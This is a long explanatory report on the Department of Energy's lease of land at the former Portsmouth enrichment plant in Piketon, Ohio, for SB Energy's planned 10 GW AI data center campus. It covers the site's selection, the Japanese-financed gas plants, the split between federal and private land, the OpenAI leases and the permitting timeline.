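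Existing site studies can also reveal reasons for delay. Groundwater under part of the K-25 property is contaminated, some of it with radioactive technetium-99. Tenants there may not use the groundwater, need DOE's approval to dig, and must protect buildings from underground vapours. About 83 acres also fall within the protected footprint of the old plant, where DOE presumed that any new building would have to convey the original plant's enormous size.

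The tax advantage is uncertain too. Perkins Coie suggested that developers on federal land would not have to worry about property tax, especially if the government used the data center. But at Oak Ridge, DOE made the tenant responsible for any property taxes on the project.

Building on federal land does not remove the main obstacles to getting power. Developers still need a grid connection, and large projects may need new power lines. Developers may also need state, tribal or local permits under federal air and water laws, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A new gas pipeline may require separate federal approval. Developers must also buy gas turbines from the same manufacturers as projects on private land, and DOE asked about long waits for power equipment in the RFI.

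These limits matter because DOE had estimated that adding power generation takes more than three times as long as building a data center. A DOE site could save much time if it had a usable grid connection with spare capacity. Without one, faster access to land would do little to shorten the wait for power.

### The case against

Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Perkins Coie, argued in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that building on federal land might be "more difficult and time-consuming" than the rapid growth of data centers allows. Before it can offer a lease, DOE must consider its own need for the land, existing land-use plans, contamination, and the interests of tribes and local communities. Developers must then satisfy the usual federal and state rules for both the data center and its power plants.

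The lawyers' argument is a convincing reason not to assume that federal land is always faster to build on. But they did not compare completed projects, so they have not shown that federal sites are slower on average. A former industrial site with power lines and a recent environmental study could still be quicker to build on than undeveloped private land.

Some supporters of DOE's programme doubt that land alone is enough. An article in C3 News Mag recommended sites with existing grid equipment and completed environmental reviews, but also called for "Special Compute Zones". In these zones, DOE could override other permitting rules, and permitting would have six-month deadlines and a presumption of approval.

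A federal lease carries political risk as well. Latitude Media noted that the law behind DOE's leases has no formula for compensating a company if the government takes back the land. In 2026 the Interior Department paid offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up their federal leases, and the outlet warned that a later administration could try something similar with data centers. A tenant could still sue if DOE broke a lease, so its protection would depend largely on the termination terms it negotiated.

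The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, opposes the programme on different grounds. Its *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that AI's benefits to the public are too unclear, and the strain on resources too uncertain, to justify giving public land to private technology companies.

### Has DOE met its targets?

DOE missed its target of starting construction by the end of 2025. Latitude Media said Portsmouth had moved faster than the other sites, but its groundbreaking ceremony wasn't until March 2026. In November, SB Energy still expected to start building the first 800 MW by the end of 2026, a year after DOE's deadline.

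Portsmouth is not on course to meet the deadline for operation at the end of 2027, because OpenAI expects the first 800 MW there in 2028. The administration announced a $100 billion AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky, only in 2026, according to *Trump Administration Repurposes Federal Land for Massive $100 Billion AI Data Center*. A smaller data center at another site could still open in time, but DOE estimates that construction takes one to two years, so work would have to begin by the end of 2026.

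Some of the delay came before any developer could apply. Biden had allowed about a month between identifying sites and inviting proposals. Under Trump, DOE issued the Oak Ridge solicitation nearly six months after the RFI, then gave companies two months to respond. Those proposals were due just 30 days before the construction deadline.

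## Why was Portsmouth chosen?

In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first four of its 16 candidate sites for AI data centers, passing over Portsmouth. Eight months later, it announced a 10 GW campus at Portsmouth, the largest project on any of its sites.

DOE's March 2026 announcements did not explain the change. They listed the benefits of building at Piketon without comparing it with the other 15 candidates. Explanations have to come from the site's history, the trade agreement that would pay for the gas plants, and the order of events.

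### The reasons DOE gave

At the groundbreaking, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said, "There's a reason we're here. It's a community with strong, hardworking people." The U.S. Department of Energy also wrote that leasing federal land "helps fast-track development". In its main announcement, the department said the data center could support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice* gives a broader purpose, to help America win a global technology race.

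Most of these reasons would apply just as well to other DOE sites. Paducah and Oak Ridge also have an experienced workforce and contaminated land that DOE wants to put back into use. Research is a better argument for Idaho or Oak Ridge, which have national laboratories on site, than for Portsmouth, which does not.

More evidence supports the claim about speed. On 17 November 2025, DOE proposed leasing 189 acres at Portsmouth and decided that the lease needed no further environmental review, according to the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2025). An SB Energy subsidiary signed the lease in February 2026, according to *SB Energy*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory. If that date is right, the lease took about three months from proposal to signing. At Oak Ridge, DOE invited proposals in September 2025 and did not plan to name a winner until the first half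 of 2026, according to Akers's DOE presentation, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (2025).

Federal land gave the project no such advantage with the grid operator, PJM. A PJM spokesperson told the trade journal POWER Magazine that PJM did not know about the gas plants until the Trump administration announced them, and that it would treat them like any other project seeking a connection (*SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*). Developers could apply by 27 April 2026 and then expect one to two years of studies before receiving a final agreement.

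### Power lines built for uranium

In its April 2025 request for information (RFI), the U.S. Department of Energy listed Portsmouth as a 3,475-acre site with rail and road links. Its builders designed it for 2.2 GW of electricity and 40 million gallons of water a day, which are huge amounts for a single factory, because gaseous diffusion was so inefficient.

The gas in the plant was uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs 349 atomic mass units, while one containing the much more common uranium-238 weighs 352. The lighter molecule's advantage at each barrier equals the square root of the weight ratio, so one pass through a perfect barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by:

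√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

That is a gain of only 0.43% per pass. The gains compound, but even with perfect barriers it would take more than 400 passes to enrich natural uranium to the 4% used in power stations, and more than 1,600 to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Real barriers were less effective, so the plant needed even more passes. Compressors ran day and night to repressurize the gas before each pass. Compressing the gas heated it, so the plant also needed a great deal of cooling water.

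In 1952 a group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply the plant with electricity. The company built two coal-fired power stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio and Clifty Creek in Indiana, which both started up in 1955 and had a combined capacity of about 2.4 GW. It also built 345-kilovolt lines to carry their output to Piketon. Higher-voltage lines can carry more power over long distances with smaller losses.

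Neither power station stood on the DOE reservation. After enrichment ended, DOE cancelled its power contract in 2003, and the electricity went to the utilities that owned the company. This left Piketon with a strong connection to the grid but no large power station of its own.

The connection has grown since the 1950s. POWER reported that the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI), a local organisation that promotes new uses for the site, has advertised up to 4,860 MW of delivery capacity there. That figure covers 138-, 345- and 765-kilovolt lines and an existing 345-kilovolt substation. It is more than twice the 2.2 GW in the RFI, but the RFI figure is the load the plant's builders had planned for, while SODI's is the power it says the surrounding lines could deliver.

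Even the larger figure, SODI's, is just under half of the 10 GW planned for the campus. Transmission lines also only carry power generated elsewhere, and DOE forecast that PJM would be short of power by 2030. SB Energy therefore plans to build its own power plants and pay for $4.2 billion of transmission work.

The old connection could still allow SB Energy to open its first buildings before all the new lines are ready. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, little more than a third of what the enrichment plant's designers planned for. But PJM would have to confirm that the existing lines have that much spare capacity, because other customers have been using the regional grid since the plant closed.

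The old water system also could not support 10 GW cooled by evaporation alone. The site's builders allowed for 40 million gallons a day. Evaporative cooling would take very roughly 20 million gallons a day for 2.2 GW of heat and around 95 million for 10 GW. Data centers can use closed cooling systems that consume far less water, so this need not stop the project.

Journalists noted the site's attractions before anyone named SoftBank. *A data center is being proposed*, a report by WOUB, a public broadcaster in Athens, Ohio, pointed to large areas of flat land, the plant's old power connections and the nearby Scioto River. WOUB said that the power equipment "may still be in place" and that it was not clear where the water would come from.

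Land is the weakest of these physical reasons. The first phase uses 189 acres, about 5% of the area in the RFI, and several other DOE sites could offer that much. SB Energy later added neighboring private land to its plans, so the federal reservation alone did not meet its needs.

### A gas plant paid for by Japan

On 17 February 2026, a month before DOE announced the campus, the Commerce Department named the first three projects that Japan would finance in the United States. One was a 9.2 GW gas-fired power plant in the Portsmouth area, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the largest in history, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says Japan to invest in energy, industrial projects* (2026). The others were an oil export terminal in Texas and an industrial diamond factory in Georgia.

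The gas plant accounted for more than 90% of the first round of spending. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) put it at $33.3 billion, compared with $2.1 billion for the terminal and $600 million for the factory.

The money comes from a trade agreement announced in July 2025. The United States agreed to a 15% tariff on most Japanese imports instead of the 25% it had threatened, and Japan pledged to invest up to $550 billion in industries such as energy, semiconductors and AI. The pledge equals about 12% of Japan's yearly economic output, according to analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis quoted by POWER. They expected most of the investment to be loans and loan guarantees from Japanese public institutions.

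A memorandum that the two governments signed in September 2025 sets out how they choose projects. As POWER described it, the process has four steps:

1. A US committee chaired by the commerce secretary recommends projects.
2. The president decides which of them to put to Japan.
3. The United States sets up a company, which it controls, to hold each investment.
4. Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to provide the money.

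Japan can refuse, but the United States may then, after consultations, take a larger share of the profits and raise tariffs on Japanese goods above 15%. The United States therefore has most of the power over what gets built. In his statement on the first three projects, which tED Magazine published, Lutnick credited President Trump with approving them.

The two governments split the cash from each project equally until Japan has recovered its money plus agreed interest. After that, the United States takes 90% and Japan 10%. If Japan provided the full $33.3 billion for the Ohio plants, the project would have to pay out $66.6 billion, leaving out interest, before Japan recovered its money. The US government would have received the other $33.3 billion by then.

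This arrangement rewards the administration for choosing projects that earn a lot of money over many years. A gas plant can do that only if it has a steady buyer for its electricity, and a 10 GW data center beside a 9.2 GW plant could buy nearly all of it. The trade agreement therefore gave the government a strong financial reason to pair the plant with a data center, although officials have not explained their thinking that way.

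Japanese companies also stood to gain. Japan's trade ministry said that Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, which all make power equipment, were interested in the Ohio project, according to DIGITIMES. SoftBank was already listed as a potential participant in the wider agreement, with up to $25 billion for large power projects. In January 2026, a month before the Commerce Department announced the gas plant, SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in the Japanese-owned SB Energy. OpenAI, which wanted large amounts of computing power, also made SB Energy the preferred developer for its multi-gigawatt campuses.

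None of this explains why the plant had to be near Portsmouth. The Commerce Department called it the "Portsmouth Powered Land Project" but gave no exact location. Two days after the announcement, local officials in Pike and Scioto counties reportedly still did not know where it would go. POWER expected it to serve data centers around Columbus, where AEP Ohio forecast 5 GW of demand by 2030. The name suggested a different plan, because developers use "powered land" for sites they offer to data centers with electricity already arranged. In March, E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* reported that the plant would power the campus on DOE's land.

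### Which came first, the land or the money?

The trade agreement may not fully explain why the project came to Piketon, because DOE proposed leasing the 189 acres in November 2025, three months before the Commerce Department named the gas plant. The proposal form listed no tenant or purpose for the land. In April 2026, the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026) identified the tenant as Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC and the purpose as AI and cloud data centers.

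New Day Data Centers, a company registered in Ohio in August 2025, had proposed a data center on the DOE site even earlier, WOUB reported. The company had no online presence, and WOUB thought it was probably a subsidiary that a larger company had created for the project. SODI's lawyer, Kevin Shoemaker, had signed a nondisclosure agreement and could not discuss the details. DOE did not answer WOUB's questions.

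New Day may have been an early name for SB Energy's project. *New Day Data Centers LLC*, an entry in the Baxtel directory, describes the company as working with DOE and SoftBank on the PORTS Technology Campus. However, the entry gives no source, and neither DOE nor SB Energy has confirmed the link in its announcements.

| Date | Land at Portsmouth | Japanese investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | DOE leaves Portsmouth out of its first four sites | The US and Japan announce their trade agreement |
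| August 2025 | New Day Data Centers registers in Ohio | |
| September 2025 | | The two governments sign the memorandum on choosing projects |
| November 2025 | DOE proposes to lease 189 acres | |
| February 2026 | An SB Energy subsidiary signs the lease, according to Baxtel | The Commerce Department announces the gas plant |
| March 2026 | DOE announces the 10 GW campus | Japan and the US reaffirm the first three projects |

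The two efforts ran side by side for months. Plans for a data center at Piketon probably existed before the government approved the gas plant, but there is no sign that they were for anything close to 10 GW. A single 189-acre lease would suit a much smaller project. Officials may have discussed the gas plant privately long before February, so the public dates don't show which idea came first.

### Local efforts to reuse the site

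SODI had been trying to attract industry to the reservation for more than a decade. DOE recognises it as the site's "community reuse organization", a local body that helps a region replace the jobs lost when a weapons plant closes. SODI worked with DOE to divide the reservation into parcels that companies could take over, and marketed the land to heavy users of electricity as the "PORTS Mega Site".

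In 2011, DOE, the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (SODI) and Ohio University began a 15-month study of what local people wanted from the site. They spoke to residents, businesses and officials in Pike, Scioto, Ross and Jackson counties, according to *Pike County nuclear site experiences cleanup, new development* in The Post, the university's student newspaper. SODI later won DOE funding to prepare the site for advanced nuclear reactors, including studies of the land and its infrastructure, according to its *Generic Design Support Activities for Advanced Reactors*.

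Two nuclear companies, including Centrus Energy, were already committed to the area. Centrus leases part of the site from DOE and holds federal licences to enrich uranium there with centrifuges, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Case Study* (2022). Centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it, use only a few percent as much electricity as the old plant's gaseous diffusion process, so Centrus can expand with far less power than that plant needed. Centrus makes high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235 and which many new reactor designs need. In July 2026, DOE gave Centrus a $900 million order that will help make the operation commercial, according to *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* (Patel, 2026).

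The other company is Oklo, which develops small nuclear reactors. In January 2026, it announced an agreement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, to build 1.2 GW of nuclear power in Pike County. The Post reported that Oklo paid almost $5.15 million for its 206 acres, or about $25,000 an acre. Oklo expects to open the first two units in 2030 and finish around 2034. An Oklo spokesperson said the company chose Piketon for its workforce and infrastructure.

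Oklo's decision supports part of Wright's argument, because Oklo has no stake in the SoftBank project and gave similar reasons for choosing the same area. But Meta wants the electricity for its data centers elsewhere in the region, including one about 100 miles away in New Albany. Oklo and Meta saw Piketon as a good place to generate power for the grid, and did not choose it as a place to put computers.

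Nuclear experience is also of limited use to SB Energy, because a gas plant does not need workers who can handle uranium and Oklo's reactors would come too late to power the campus's first buildings. SODI probably helped by dividing up the land, studying it and building support in the surrounding counties, which would save time for any developer.

### What is the American Energy Hub?

In October 2026, local leaders met in Piketon to discuss the economic effects of "the American Energy Hub and the PORTS Technology Campus" (J News Network, *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County*, 2026). The next day, DOE's cleanup chief, Tim Walsh, was in Cincinnati to promote the investment (Steffen, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, 2026).

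"American Energy Hub" is a DOE label for redeveloped weapons sites, not a second project next to the campus. Walsh introduced the American Energy Hubs initiative in June as a way to turn former Manhattan Project and Cold War sites over to energy production and manufacturing (Department of Energy, *Walsh Lays Out Vision for American Energy Hubs at Intergovernmental Meeting*, 2026). In August, DOE applied the name to Paducah and described Portsmouth as another energy hub, which it had announced in March (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site*, 2026).

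A hub does not have to include a data center. At Oak Ridge, DOE uses the name for a group of nuclear businesses, many of them on land it has transferred to the local community, according to DOE's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026). The initiative cannot be the reason DOE chose Portsmouth, because DOE introduced it three months after announcing the campus.

### Did companies compete for Portsmouth?

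DOE's announcements do not mention a competition for Portsmouth or explain how SB Energy became the developer. DOE has disclosed how it chose developers at other sites. It selected the Paducah developers after a public request for offers. At Savannah River, it chose the engineering company Amentum after a competitive request for proposals, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

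Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers*, a law firm's review of DOE's invitations to developers, covers the four sites picked in July 2025, which do not include Portsmouth. In her presentation on 4 December 2025, Akers wrote that DOE was "committed to a competitive process for all sites". The line appears below a list of the same four sites, so it may not have applied to Portsmouth. DOE had already proposed the Portsmouth lease before the presentation.

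The legal route DOE took at Portsmouth makes a direct deal plausible. In the RFI, DOE cited the Atomic Energy Act as its main authority for leasing land to companies. For Portsmouth, it relied on the Hall Amendment, which lets it lease property at weapons facilities it is closing or converting, and on a regulation about using such property for economic development. Under that regulation, a transfer starts when a potential buyer or tenant sends a proposal to the local DOE manager, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). The land must already be on DOE's list of available property, according to the 2025 text on CustomsMobile. A company can therefore start the process without waiting for DOE to invite bids.

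This evidence suggests that DOE negotiated directly with SB Energy, but DOE could also have approached other companies privately, or received other proposals and rejected them.

A direct deal could also explain why DOE left Portsmouth out of the public competition in July 2025. If a developer was already preparing a proposal for the site, DOE had no need to include it. New Day registered a few weeks later, which fits this account but could equally be a coincidence. DOE may simply have thought the other four sites were more ready.

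The quick lease suggests that skipping a competition can save months. But without a rival offer to compare with SB Energy's, outsiders have little basis for judging whether another company would have paid more for the land or contributed more to the cleanup.

### Which reasons hold up best?

When DOE announced a campus at Paducah, Portsmouth's sister plant, it cited existing transmission, water, fiber-optic connections and available land, much the same advantages as at Portsmouth. But the Portsmouth campus would be more than five times as large as the one at Paducah, where developers plan a 1.8 GW data center with 2 GW of gas-fired generation.

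The physical advantages the two plants share can explain why both attracted a data center, but probably not why Portsmouth's is so much larger. The best explanations for the jump to 10 GW are Portsmouth's $33.3 billion of Japanese financing for power plants and its developer's parent company, which was working closely with OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because the local grids differ and Paducah's developers may have had their own reasons to build less.

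The old power lines are the best-supported reason for choosing Portsmouth. They gave it an advantage over most undeveloped land, and Oklo's separate decision to build nearby suggests that the area's infrastructure is valuable to other energy companies too. There is less evidence for Wright's explanation, the local workforce. Oklo also mentioned the workforce, but neither Wright nor Oklo compared Piketon's workers with those at other sites.

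It is still unclear who first proposed a large AI campus at Piketon. If New Day was acting for SoftBank, then SoftBank was interested in the site by August 2025. That was weeks after DOE left Portsmouth off its list and six months before the Commerce Department announced the gas plant.

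## How much of the campus stands on federal land?

None of the campus stands on federal land yet, because SB Energy has not built a data center anywhere in Pike County. DOE has leased 189 acres of the Portsmouth Site for the project, enough for perhaps one to three of the 17 planned buildings. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that SB Energy told investors it expects to put a substantial majority of the buildings outside DOE's property.

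### What DOE has leased

The tenant is Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, an SB Energy affiliate. In an environmental form dated 29 April 2026, the Department of Energy called the 189 acres "Batch 1" and described a lease with several phases. The tenant may use the land for AI and cloud data centers and related equipment. In the first phase, it must work out whether the campus is feasible there and what permits, design and construction it would need. It must also substantially complete an environmental site assessment, which checks whether earlier activities contaminated the land.

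This is more tentative than DOE's public description. On 20 March, DOE announced that it was leasing the land "for the construction of the data center campus". Nearly six weeks later, the tenant, SB Energy, still had to find out what it could build, so signing the lease had not settled whether it could build there. The assessment is not a sign of trouble, because any developer would want to test the ground at a former uranium plant.

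The Department of Energy (DOE) has used two categorical exclusions from detailed environmental review for this land. It applied the first, which covers property transfers, to the lease in November 2025. It applied the second, which covers studying and monitoring a site, to the tenant's assessment in April. Neither covers building or running a data center, so DOE may have another decision to make before construction starts on the leased land.

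The tenant, the acreage, the permitted use and the required assessment are public, as is SB Energy's promise to help pay for the site's cleanup. But DOE did not give the rent or the length of the lease in its two forms or its March announcements. It also did not explain what the tenant must do to move from assessment to construction, who would own the buildings when the lease ended, or what would happen if SB Energy abandoned the project. By contrast, DOE published its position on most of these points when it invited proposals for Oak Ridge. The name "Batch 1" suggests that DOE had more land in mind for later, but DOE does not mention a second batch in the forms.

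The 20-year lease term that OpenAI and SB Energy announced in August applies to the data centers, not to DOE's land. For any building on the 189 acres, SB Energy would need DOE's land lease to run at least until OpenAI's lease ends. If that building opened in 2028, the land lease would have to run until at least 2048.

### How the plans spread to private land

In March, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) presented the campus as a development on its own property. It expected work to begin in 2026 with an initial phase on the 189 acres. On 7 April, DOE's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) still described the entire data center as "on leased land" at the Portsmouth Site.

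SB Energy had started surveying neighboring private parcels in late 2025, months before the groundbreaking ceremony, according to documents that Forster examined. The company was therefore considering private land while DOE was announcing a campus on federal land. It may not have decided to build on it, since developers often study more land than they use.

The documents accompanied SB Energy's application to Ohio EPA on 28 May for permission to disturb streams and wetlands. In the application, the company placed the "10 GW data center complex", gas plants, substations and other infrastructure on about 1,016 acres of private land. Most of the land was farmland north and east of the old enrichment plant, owned by the companies Woodburn Heights, Green Eyes and Roe Farms. SB Energy held options to buy it.

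The application included two possible layouts. One had clusters of smaller buildings that avoided every stream and wetland. The other had fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would do the most damage to streams and wetlands. SB Energy preferred neither, and told Forster it would develop a final layout during permitting.

At about the same time, SB Energy asked for the project to join FAST-41, the federal permitting programme. Its notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, gave a much larger area, about 2,700 acres of private land. The company asked for help with a permit for that land and said it was not requesting any DOE permitting support "at this time". The notice also referred to "SB Energy-owned private lands", although the state application described options to buy.

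In June, an SB Energy spokesperson told Forster that the company was planning only one 10 GW campus, with the capacity shared between the federal and private land. These filings could be read as plans for a second. The company had not decided how to divide the 10 GW between the federal and private land. The day after the spokesperson's statement, the Permitting Council announced that the project would combine the DOE site with "nearby private land".

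By autumn, plans for the private part of the project were much more specific. Salley found state filings from September and October for six large data center buildings near Bobo Road and another computing project along Dutch Run Road. Salley also reported on SB Energy's registration statement, a document that US companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed where it expected to put most of the buildings. A company can face legal claims if it misleads investors in a registration statement, so the disclosure is better evidence of SB Energy's intentions than the speeches in March.

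SB Energy then cut the area in its state application by more than half, to under 500 acres, Forster reported in November. The company told him it still planned 10 GW, made up of "multiple standalone projects", not all of which were in the application.

| Date | Source of the description | Land | What it would hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | DOE's announcements | Federal, with an initial phase on 189 acres | The 10 GW campus |
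| 28 May 2026 | SB Energy's Ohio EPA application | About 1,016 private acres | A 10 GW complex, including gas plants |
| By 11 June 2026 | SB Energy's FAST-41 notice | About 2,700 private acres | A 10 GW complex, including gas plants |
| November 2026 | SB Energy's revised Ohio EPA filings | Under 500 private acres | Part of the campus |
| 18 November 2026 | Pike County's term sheet | "Several thousand acres" at and around the site | Up to 17 data center buildings |
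| Late November 2026 | Permitting Dashboard | About 1,300 private acres | Two data center buildings |

The figures cover different parts of the campus, so the differences between them do not show that it is growing or shrinking. Even the two most recent permitting figures are hard to reconcile. The federal dashboard may include whole properties while the state filings include only the area SB Energy intends to develop, but neither agency has explained the difference.

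The two descriptions of a complete 10 GW complex allow a rough estimate of what the federal land could hold:

- At the density in the state application, 189 acres would hold 10 GW × 189 ÷ 1,016, or about 1.9 GW.
- At the density in the FAST-41 notice, the same land would hold 10 GW × 189 ÷ 2,700, or about 0.7 GW.

Between 7% and 19% of the campus, or roughly one to three of its 17 buildings, is on federal land. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists the DOE lease as covering only the first building, which is at the low end of that range. The federal land could hold more of the campus if SB Energy built only data centers on it, or less if contamination made some of it unusable. DOE could also lease out more land as the cleanup advances.

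### What OpenAI agreed to rent

OpenAI has agreed to rent the whole campus, regardless of who owns the land under each building. Salley reported that SB Energy's registration statement lists 17 buildings with a total IT capacity of 8,024 MW. One group of nine buildings has 4,248 MW and another of eight has 3,776 MW, or 472 MW per building in each group. If the six buildings near Bobo Road each have that capacity, they would provide 2,832 MW, about 35% of the total.

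An OpenAI affiliate signed a 20-year lease for each building, each with a different SB Energy subsidiary, according to Baxtel. The leases are "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent. Separate leases should make it easier for SB Energy to finance and open the buildings one at a time. They also mean a problem with one building need not stop the others.

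OpenAI wrote in August that it will pay for capacity only once it is complete and available. SB Energy must therefore finance construction before it receives any rent. NVIDIA's guarantee is meant to help with that financing by making the rent more dependable. It covers the first nine buildings and is worth up to $105 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

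NVIDIA would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent in certain ways or missed a payment and did not then make it, according to the terms Cape Fear Advisors quotes. The guarantee takes effect for each lease when that lease begins, and the maximum payment declines over 20 years. The guarantee therefore appears to protect lenders if OpenAI stops paying for a finished building, but not if SB Energy never finishes it.

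NVIDIA can choose to guarantee the other eight buildings too. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, an announcement by the developer's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes this as an option to support another 3.75 GW of IT capacity. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI must find another guarantor if NVIDIA declines. Nearly half of the contracted capacity therefore had no guarantor when the companies announced the deal.

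The sums are very large for a company of SB Energy's size. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing, puts SB Energy's expected spending on data centers at $173 billion over about six years. That includes two smaller projects in Texas but not servers or chips, which the tenants supply. SB Energy had just under $1 billion in unrestricted cash at the end of September.

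Quartr also lists $439 billion in contracted future revenue, mostly from leases on 8.8 GW of IT capacity at Piketon and in Texas. If rent were proportional to capacity, the first nine Piketon buildings would account for about $212 billion of that, and NVIDIA's guarantee would cover roughly half of their rent. The guarantee would help SB Energy borrow, but lenders would still depend heavily on OpenAI.

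Selling shares would raise only about 3% to 4% of the planned spending. SB Energy hopes to raise between $5 billion and $7 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE. The company had not set a price or number of shares when it announced its filing in September, and the SEC had not cleared the sale. In October, the company was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

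OpenAI has publicly set conditions on matters such as permits and financing, and the leases also allow either side to terminate in some circumstances. Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI has remedies and termination rights tied to milestones. SB Energy may terminate if the required guarantees are not provided on time. The 17 leases are binding contracts, so they are stronger evidence of demand than an announcement alone, but they do not guarantee that SB Energy will build all 17 data centers.

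### Which reviews apply on each kind of land

NEPA applies to the 189 acres because DOE is leasing them out, and to the adjacent private land because SB Energy needs a permit there from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

The Corps regulates filling in rivers, streams and many wetlands under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, and building in or altering navigable waters under Section 10 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899. SB Energy applied for an individual permit, the type the Corps uses for projects whose effects are too large for its standard permits. The Corps must prepare an environmental assessment before deciding, and it is consulting the US Fish and Wildlife Service about the northern long-eared bat and other bats that may live on the land.

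Ohio EPA separately decides whether SB Energy may disturb streams and wetlands. These water rules can also apply on federal land, including the DOE site, if construction there would affect protected waters. Gas plants need approval from the state siting board whether or not they are on federal land.

Under FAST-41, agencies need the Permitting Council's approval to extend important deadlines in the published timetable. SB Energy argued that the project qualified because it would cost more than $200 million, needed a NEPA review and was not eligible for a shortened one. It cited the Corps' NEPA review of the neighboring private farmland, which was needed because of the streams and wetlands there. The project thus entered FAST-41 because of the private land, although DOE had promoted it as a reuse of federal land.

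The programme makes the reviews' deadlines easier to follow than their substance. In July, the Permitting Dashboard's *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for PORTS Technology Campus* listed no public meetings or comment periods. Anyone who wanted to see SB Energy's application had to request it from the Corps' office in Huntington, West Virginia.

Splitting the campus into separate projects also makes its overall effects harder to assess. The DOE official who signed the two forms certified that the department had not "segmented" the proposals, meaning that it had not divided a larger project to avoid a detailed review. Leasing and testing land are steps in their own right, and DOE can still study construction later. But the forms cover only leasing and testing, and the dashboard describes the project under federal review as only two data center buildings, so neither amounts to a review of all 17.

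### Permits and construction so far

The Corps' environmental assessment and permit decision are behind schedule. On 28 September, the Permitting Council's director gave the Corps more time, and the Permitting Dashboard now lists 29 January 2027 as the end of federal permitting.

The delay followed a change to the project area. Forster reported that the council's document explaining the extension said SB Energy had redrawn the boundaries "to avoid a cultural site", and that this greatly reduced the impact on sensitive cultural resources. When Forster asked about the site, SB Energy did not address it, but said there were "multiple reasons" for removing the parcels, including how well they connected with the rest of the development. The Corps did not reply to his questions, so it is not publicly known what the site is.

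The smaller area is a benefit if SB Energy leaves the removed parcels alone. But the company still plans to build 10 GW, and it may apply later to build elsewhere. It would then need another Corps permit for any part that disturbed protected waters.

The expected start of construction has also moved. In August, Forster found an October start date in SB Energy's latest state application. By November, the company was aiming for the end of the year, although it was beginning limited grading away from waterways. Salley also found that SB Energy had authorization for managing stormwater during construction.

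None of this is data center construction. SB Energy's registration statement, as quoted in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026), listed the company's two Texas data centers as under construction and its remaining projects, including the one at Piketon, as "under development". Quartr's summary of the 19 November amendment still lists the Piketon capacity as "not under construction".

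### What the federal site contributes

DOE argues that leasing federal land speeds up development and puts a former weapons site back into use. SB Energy still says it will build on both federal and private land, and OpenAI says the campus spans private land and "remediated land controlled by the Department of Energy". On this view, the Portsmouth Site is the starting point for a larger development, and the location of the property line matters little to the region.

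Forster's reporting for WOUB supports a more sceptical reading. In June, he wrote that most of the complex might be built on private property, even though officials had broken ground on federal land. After OpenAI joined in August, he wrote that it was unclear whether its first buildings would be on the DOE site. WOUB also could not establish how much of the site was clean enough to build on, and DOE expects the cleanup to continue into the 2030s.

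The most important open question is where the first buildings will go. DOE promised an initial phase on the 189 acres, and Baxtel places the first building there, but the two buildings on the federal dashboard are on private land. SB Energy has not said publicly whether the first 800 MW will be on federal or private land. If all of it goes on private land, the federal lease will have contributed much less to the early schedule than DOE suggested.

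Some of the old plant's advantages extend beyond DOE's land. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy attributed some of the available capacity on nearby power lines to the plant's closure in its registration statement. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to rely largely on the existing grid. Those lines could also supply a building on a neighboring farm.

DOE's water system could also serve buildings both on and off federal land. OpenAI says the data centers will recirculate their cooling water, but they will need a large amount to fill the system at the start. The developers are working with DOE to use the site's existing pipes and equipment. OpenAI's leases include milestones for connecting water, so failing to reach an agreement with DOE could delay even the buildings that are not on federal land. This gives DOE some influence over the whole campus, although SB Energy could seek another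 supply.

The federal site has also brought the project political support that a purely private development might not have received. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick helped break ground in March, and the Permitting Council promoted the campus as part of President Trump's plan for American dominance in AI. That support may help when agencies set their priorities, but private data centers can join FAST-41 too. Political support also did not keep the Corps on schedule after SB Energy had to redraw the project around a cultural site.

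## How would the campus be powered, and who pays?

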